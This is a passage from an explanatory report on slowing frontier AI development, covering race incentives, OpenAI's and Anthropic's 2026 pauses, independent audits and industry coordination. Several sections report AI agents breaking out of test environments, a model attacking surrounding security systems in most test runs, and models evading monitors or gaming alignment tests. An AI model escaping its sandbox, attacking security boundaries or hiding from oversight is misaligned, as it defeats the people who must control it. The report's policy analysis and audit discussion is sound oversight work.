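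More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. If the two fully hostile teams can see how skilled both are, the leader's level of safety can be no higher than its lead, or its rival will skip precautions and overtake it. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises from one half to two thirds. Teams that are nearly equal in skill take almost no precautions.

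An auditor could do harm by revealing how close the competitors are while saying little about their safety. But this is not a general argument against audits, because the teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are, not how careful they are, and have no way to prove that they will keep a promise to be cautious.

The model also has only one race with one winner. Real companies release new AI systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. That makes cooperation easier, as long as no single release decides the race.

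### What a delay costs

Dean Ball described the commercial pressure in a June 2026 essay on US government restrictions, quoted by Willison (2026). Developers spend enormous sums training a frontier model and earn back much of the cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore leaves less time to recover the cost. Ball adds that companies building data centres for $100 billion are counting on customers worldwide.

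Suppose a model has 24 weeks before a rival's next release overtakes it. If the developer delays the model by six weeks and the rival does not delay, the model loses a quarter of that time. If both delay by six weeks, the model still gets its 24 weeks, only later. A joint slowdown still costs the developer money, because it has to pay for its data centres in the meantime, but it avoids losing customers to a faster competitor.

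Investors add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed in August over pausing. Anthropic went public in November. The week before it announced its training delay, its shares fell below their initial public offering price of $83, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On the day of the announcement, they were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders punish a six-week delay.

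Some commercial pressure favours caution. Albergotti (2026) argues in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI had to fix its rogue agents for its own sake, because a company with unreliable products won't last long: "Safety is the product." The risk of losing staff also favours caution. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems. These pressures make racing less worthwhile even for an executive who thinks catastrophe unlikely, but they mostly favour fixing the faults that customers and staff can see.

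### OpenAI's slowdown

OpenAI slowed down because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described how the company had responded to the break-in. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the workloads one by one. After a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers studied model behaviour in smaller runs. Many Astra workloads were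 also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also adopted monitoring that would keep using compute after the pause ended. Automated detectors now check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the monitored models produce, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. On a fixed number of chips, monitoring would take up about one chip in six.

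In August, the two-week pause was already over and only some of the work was still on hold, so *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) overstated the situation by calling it an indefinite training halt. Dupré also quoted OpenAI's safety lead Mia Glaese as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The largest run resumed on 28 August, ten days after the post, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

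OpenAI seems to have used the time well. In a test based on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, so the pause does not account for all of the improvement.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the slowdown. Four days before OpenAI's post, it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios noted the reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public. Despite slowing down, OpenAI released what it called a "generational leap" within weeks. It could do so partly because the slowdown was short. It also moved most of the freed compute to other models.

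### Amodei's essay and the replies

Dario Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI fundamentally untenable. He changed his mind about slowing on 12 September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were AI's growing role in building AI and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

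Amodei proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators straight away, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators make a slowdown easier to check, but they don't slow anything down themselves. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei relied on the whole industry acting together for the limits on speed.

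Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed Dario Amodei within hours. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman called the evaluators a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". Musk said he agreed. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described the three as calling for a global slowdown. In the replies these articles quote, only Altman promised to do anything, and his promise was to give evaluators access rather than to slow progress. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

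Such quick agreement does not show whether a company is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a company would welcome a joint slowdown because it wants one. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also welcome one, because it gains when its rivals slow down. Only actions that require a company to give something up can distinguish the two cases.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined possible legislation and listed the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. The company had put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make future models more capable. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it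 could detect misuse better. Dozens of technical staff had moved from work on capabilities to alignment and security, and more than 100 others were following, according to Parekh. Staff and models had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. If a generation of models takes six months, 14 days is about 8% of it, and Anthropic can keep using the previous model for research during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, a third to a half of a generation.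 He describes the 14 days as a small first step, so Anthropic may extend them. For now, the difference between two weeks and two or three months roughly indicates how much more slowing he would accept if his competitors had to do the same.

### What they released meanwhile

GPT-6 Astra came out nine days before Amodei's first essay. Anthropic also published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. On 9 November, it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. Anthropic's pause in general releases became public three weeks after the Fable and Mythos release, one of its biggest of the year.

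The calls for pacing had little visible effect on the autumn's releases, but releases are a late indicator. Developers had begun work on most of these models before September, and a model whose training starts in January instead of November will reach customers later in 2027. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled covers a period that ended before the training delay began. Any effect of that delay will appear in next year's models, and only if Anthropic doesn't make up the lost weeks with faster research.

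### Could a company simply stop?

A company that pauses on its own raises little antitrust concern because it makes no agreement with anyone, as Lawfare explains. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing the effects of one developer pausing alone, according to Axios.

Olle Häggström wants companies to stop anyway. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down a little when he ought to stop the car. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors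 do. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin replied in its defence.

Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes developers can make powerful AI safe, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his view, a leading company can improve the whole industry. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He admits that leading also speeds up the field, and that a company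 can influence others this way without leading, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, focuses on both admissions. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that the safety practices it spreads are still woefully inadequate. If it can spread them from second place, it has less reason to stay in first. This is a good argument for accepting a smaller lead but a weaker one for leaving the race, since a company with no frontier models would have little left to demonstrate and its researchers might join competitors.

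*Racing to the Precipice* offers some support for leaving the race. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk falls from two thirds to one half if one of three teams drops out. But the teams in this calculation are equally careful. If the one that leaves is much more careful than the others, losing its caution could outweigh the benefit of having fewer teams. Much of the dispute over Anthropic is about whether it is that much more careful. A dramatic exit might also persuade governments to act. SURA's supporters are counting on this effect, which the model leaves out.

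### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Some critics doubt the warnings or the priorities of those who give them. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says the word "frontier" works as a moat, protecting a leading business from challengers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay" that. Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

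Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had defended Anthropic against similar criticism in a long post on X in August. A detailed defence of Anthropic's policies preserved in The Code/X Archive points out that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would likewise restrain the very best models but not those catching up, which would hurt the leading companies' business.

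This is a fair answer to the charge that pacing would give the leaders a moat, but only if the limits let challengers keep advancing while the leaders wait. If all the leading companies slow down equally, they keep their positions. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Marketing is not a very convincing explanation for everything the companies did. A company that only wanted publicity would hardly need to delay its largest training run, or move over a hundred people away from building its next product. The warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger backed him publicly while still working at Anthropic. But sincere people can choose the policies that suit their employer. Curi and colleagues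 quote a post by Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, who wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. If he is right, what Anthropic and OpenAI lobby for is better evidence of their intentions than their chief executives' essays.

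## Independent audits of AI companies

People outside a frontier AI company mostly have to trust what it publishes about its own safety. Brundage's first proposal is to let independent auditors examine the company directly, with access as deep and frequent as a nuclear safety inspector's. Such an inspector can walk through the plant, read the logs and question the operators, rather than rely on the company's answers to a questionnaire.

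Most outside testing of AI is much narrower. For example, a specialist firm might spend three weeks testing whether a model can break into computer networks. The firm would learn how well that model hacked under those conditions, but not whether the company has a stronger model that only its staff use, whether thieves could copy the model, or whether managers would delay a release after a bad result.

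A hacking test can itself be dangerous. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the four break-ins that the company found in its own test records all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. The test scores measured only Claude's hacking skill, so somebody had to inspect the environment to find the open connection.

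### What an audit examines

Most of the method comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). The paper defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification establishes whether a statement is true, while evaluation measures how good something is. Both require information that the company does not publish.

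Three of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, which carries out such assessments, and two work at the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that is one of AVERI's donors. Their experience is useful, but several of them would gain if audits became common.

They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing AI, for instance for cyberattacks or weapons
- AI systems behaving in ways that nobody intended
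- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm

Slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, are outside the scope.

Auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A company's best-known product may be tightly controlled while an internal tool has far broader permissions. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after a test. Two systems that are safe separately may be unsafe when connected. Even if a company protects its public service well, a thief who copies a model from poorly guarded research servers can run it without any safeguards.

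Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records help show what a company has been training. Governance covers who makes safety decisions, what they do after an incident, and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

How much auditors can find depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access lets them see everything, including its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Auditors may also need a version without safeguards to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. They need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of how the company used its chips, too.

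Auditors can only check a company against some standard, and existing laws contain few detailed ones. The main standard will often be the company's own safety policy, so a company that promises little could pass a thorough audit.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or several years, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. They set the last two dates in the table in January 2026, assuming that large investments would come soon.

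| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When auditors might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

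At AAL-1, auditors test one system and rely largely on the company's own statements about everything else. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They can't establish that staff follow the documents, or rule out abilities that only a more skilful tester would uncover.

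AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they have seen themselves. They repeat some of the company's own tests, read records of decisions, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. This can expose negligence and selective reporting of good results. But the auditors assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss a secret training run.

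At AAL-3, auditors can inspect the whole company over several years and follow major decisions as the company makes them. With full access and a reliable account of how the company uses its chips, auditors should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They could still miss a very sophisticated fraud that involved collusion between several parties or tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips.

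AAL-4 is meant for a skilled, well-funded company that may be cheating. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs, but they could not rule out a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" confirmation, and one use they have in mind is an agreement between the United States and China.

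The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. It judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible as of January. The methods auditors can use now are therefore good at finding mistakes but less suited to detecting lies, which a company must also worry about when deciding whether to trust a rival.

### Checking one claim

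An AI company might claim, "we monitor our most capable internal model". In mid-July, Anthropic's most capable model was Model 2, which the company used only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors such use.

The auditor would first make the claim more precise. Monitoring could mean that software checks the model's actions as they happen and can block them, or that it reads the records afterwards. Anthropic treats the two separately, and also has a section on monitoring during training and testing. An auditor should insist that the claim cover training and testing, because the models broke out during tests in 2026. Suppose the company agrees to this wording: software checks everything the model does inside the company, including in training and tests, and a staff member looks at every serious alert within an hour.

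At AAL-1, the auditor reads the monitoring policy, interviews the person in charge and asks for a written statement. The company has already failed to support its claim if the policy leaves out tests. If the documents are in order, the auditor can report only that they are in order.

An AAL-2 auditor would then check the logs. If the monitoring software missed 1% of the model's sessions, a random sample of 300 sessions would include at least one missed session about 95% of the time. If the software missed only one session in 10,000, the same sample would include a missed session about 3% of the time. The auditor could also stage misbehaviour to see whether the software raised an alert, and check how long staff took to respond to real alerts. METR tried something similar at OpenAI. Its stress test of the company's internal monitoring uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims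 Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Sampling works only if the list of sessions is complete. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July but missed another set of runs with internet access. It noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, and they included a fourth break-in, from January, that predated the three it had already disclosed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It might not have found the January break-in without having to prepare for METR's auditors.

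An AAL-3 auditor would start with the company's chips and check which models use them. If the known models account for only 90% of the company's computing, somebody has to explain the other 10%, because an unlisted model might be using it. A rival could still suspect that the company had falsified its records. Ruling that out would take AAL-4, which includes surprise inspections of data centres and logs that reveal any tampering.

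All this would establish that the monitoring exists and covers what the company says it covers, but not that the software could catch a very capable model trying to avoid notice. To establish that, the auditors would also have to evaluate how well the monitoring works, and the methods for doing so are much less settled.

An honest company can also be wrong about its safeguards. Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters), according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). After that disclosure, the company's retrospective assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons became less favourable.

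### METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the closest things to such audits so far. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, which argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at AAL-1.

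In May 2026 METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of Anthropic's February risk report. One covered the report as it stood, and the other covered changes that Anthropic was expected to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could therefore see what had changed, which they cannot do when a company corrects a draft in private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found a significant omission in Anthropic's overall argument, which did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

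METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report in the autumn, with very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

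The November review was part of METR's much longer assessment inside Anthropic, which produced the estimate that progress had doubled. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating, so it thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

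Anthropic had thus described the trend that *Pacing the Frontier* is about too reassuringly, and outsiders with access to its data corrected the description. The two autumn reviews addressed different questions, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, the reviewers who had only a report to read mostly said that its evidence was too weak, while those who had the data could say in which direction it was wrong.

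Anthropic widened METR's access in October, though too late for that month's review. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, plus company computers and workspace, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. According to the headline, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, this looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1, though six people cannot examine everything a company of several thousand does.

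### The other companies and AVERI

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR says that, except where the report states otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

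The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praised OpenAI's external testing. It recommended that Google DeepMind set up an independent audit, name an executive responsible for risk, and clarify who has authority to make decisions.

Brundage describes AVERI's pilot audits as an attempt "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", that is, to show that a new kind of audit can work and leave routine audits to others. AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The free use of their models is worth money to a research institute, but it can't be used to pay salaries.

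### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell an outside evaluator. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

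The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that he had been told the reason for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR, and that he had been given no other details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

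OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI called the violations a breach of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can share information in good faith and still break a rule. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not explained which rule the researchers broke or how. The company has a legitimate interest in controlling what employees share, since it could hardly open its systems to evaluators if each employee decided alone what to hand over. But an AAL-2 audit depends on interviews, and employees will say less if they think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator.

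A written agreement made before the audit would help both the company and the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want such agreements to specify what auditors may examine and how they may use it, and to provide for quick mediation of disputes. They also want protected channels for whistleblowers. An employee should be able to check what the agreement allows before talking to the auditor. If OpenAI had a clear agreement like this with METR, publishing the relevant rules would do much to settle their dispute.

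### How audits could support a slowdown

Dario Amodei calls evaluators inside the companies "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this passage to dispute it. Anthropic has promised, for example, not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days after training it. Competitors cannot see whether it keeps that promise. An evaluator with access to the logs could compare the date training ended with the date researchers first used the model.

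How thorough such a check must be depends on how much the companies distrust each other. In the assurance game, company A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose A puts that chance at only 40%. An auditor examines B and reports that it is keeping its promise. If the auditor never accuses an honest company and fails to catch a share m of the cheats, A should now believe that B is slowing down with probability

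p = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × m)

An auditor who catches one cheat in ten raises A's confidence only to 43%. Catching half of them raises it to 57%, which is enough, and catching nine in ten raises it to 87%. If A has three rivals and needs to be almost 80% sure of each, the auditors have to catch about five cheats in six.

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 would probably fall well short of that if B were hiding a training run, because they are not designed to catch deliberate deception. A clean report would leave A almost as doubtful as before. These audits could help more if A mainly feared that B would be careless or would interpret a vague promise in its own favour. Companies could therefore begin with modest promises that are easy to check and add stricter ones as auditing improves.

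Audits also need to be fast. If a new generation of models takes six months, a six-month audit will expose a company's cheating only after the company has won. Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lapse automatically when something important changes, with software monitoring for such changes between auditors' visits. In a slowdown, a sudden rise in the computing power a company uses for training could suspend its certificate until auditors found out why.

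Each company would also want its rivals to undergo the same checks. METR's pilot with four competing companies suggests that one evaluator can work with all of them at once, though there was no slowdown to enforce at the time. A race can become more dangerous when competitors know how close they are to each other, so auditors should tell them whether a company has kept within the limit but reveal as little as possible about how good its models are. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled was valuable to the public, but it may also have given other companies a reason to hurry.

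### Who pays, and who can end the audit

Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors. This gives auditors a reason to please the companies, even if the fee does not depend on the result, because they could lose the next contract over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors earned much of their income from a few large clients. They also mention Boeing, which had too much say in certifying its own 737 MAX.

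Brundage and colleagues do not settle on an alternative to companies paying their own auditors. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Regulators could run a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would no longer allow a company to pay for its own audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between a company and its auditors should wait before working on its audits. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their licences, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States.

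METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but Gyges argues that it is still not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. He adds that it has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. In his view, it cannot resemble the government supervisors inside banks to whom Amodei compares the evaluators.

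He is right about the authority, because a company can end a voluntary audit just when it becomes inconvenient. But ending one would be public, and competitors in a slowdown would become suspicious. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors likewise assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times, which counts somewhat against the charge that it is too close to the company. But the social ties are real, and a rival that suspects favouritism would be wise to ask for a second auditor.

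### Trade secrets and redaction

A thorough auditor sees the information that a company's competitors would most like to have. The risk of a leak grows when the same auditor works for several companies, because the auditor may reveal one company's methods to another, even by accident. Companies about to merge solve a similar problem with small "clean teams", who can see the confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly protect secrets by reading the most sensitive documents only at the company's offices or on its computers.

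Cryptography can protect some secrets more reliably. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August on a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model without access to its weights, and Google could not see the test questions. This prevents the company from training the model on those questions and the evaluator from leaking the model. It is an advance for tests of a single model, but it does little for the rest of an audit, in which somebody has to read internal messages and ask why a manager overruled the safety team.

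Redaction protects secrets after the audit, but it can also hide embarrassing findings. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. For the November review, it could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose any removal and whether the missing information was important to the findings. This is better than undisclosed redaction, although readers still have to trust METR's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary after the auditor confirmed it was fair.

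Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this asks for too much trust for now. The science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for experts to agree on standards if they must rely on private judgements. Her concern applies mainly to safety questions, where other researchers may interpret the same evidence differently. A statement that a company used no more than the agreed number of chips needs less explanation, and several auditors could confirm it without publishing the records.

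### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred full-time staff in total to assess the safety of frontier AI. When they wrote, METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. If AAL-3 needed 20 full-time people at each of six companies, those 120 people would be a large part of the field. METR used about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company.

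AI auditing could grow by recruiting from universities, accounting firms and the much larger computer security industry. A lead auditor would hire specialists for parts of each audit and take responsibility for the whole. Former employees of AI companies know where to look, but many still own shares in them, so they could advise on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. AI agents could read more logs than any team of people could, as Claude did when it reviewed 9.2 million suspicious records for Anthropic. If an audit used the company's own model, someone would have to check that it assessed the company fairly.

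Auditing could also expand too quickly. If a law required hundreds of audits before there were enough competent auditors, companies could buy quick, shallow audits. For a slowdown, it would be better to start with the few leading companies, where Brundage and colleagues also want AAL-2 first.

### False reassurance

The public often believes that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less. People could misunderstand an AI audit in the same way, with worse results if a company or government then took risks it would otherwise have avoided. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level, what the auditors did not examine, and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. This would help careful readers, but a company might still advertise only that it had passed.

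Cotra has a more basic objection. She values outside verification but thinks the discussion of it is premature. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because it learned to pass them during training. Even experienced auditors with full access would face the same uncertainty.

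This objection is strong against treating an audit as proof that a model is safe, but weaker against using audits in a slowdown. Much of what rivals need to know in a slowdown is more ordinary, such as how many chips a company used for training, when training began and which models its researchers worked with. Auditors could confirm many of these facts even if nobody knew how to measure alignment. Auditors' judgements about safety will go out of date sooner than these facts. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because those models could not do enough damage. That reasoning weakens with each stronger model the company builds.

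## Coordination between AI companies

Brundage's second proposal is that AI companies work out together what to promise about slowing down, in the groups they already have and in new ones. They have to agree on this before an auditor can check whether they are keeping their promises. When John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he similarly asked companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved."

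### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a nonprofit industry association that works mainly on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*, so it cannot help with Brundage's fourth proposal, to push for legislation.

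Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum under a board with one representative from each member company, and members' fees fund the Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. AVERI, Brundage's institute, budgeted $13 million for 14 staff over two years. At that cost per person, $3 million would pay for six or seven people for a year.

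To join the Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and clearly intend to contribute. It does not have to be a leading company. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

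- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safeguards)
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping to make weapons or acting autonomously

The third category is the most relevant to a slowdown, because a company that found a dangerous ability in its newest model could warn the others. But the categories do not include how much compute a company is using for training or when it plans its next release. The Forum's description also includes no obligation to act on a warning.

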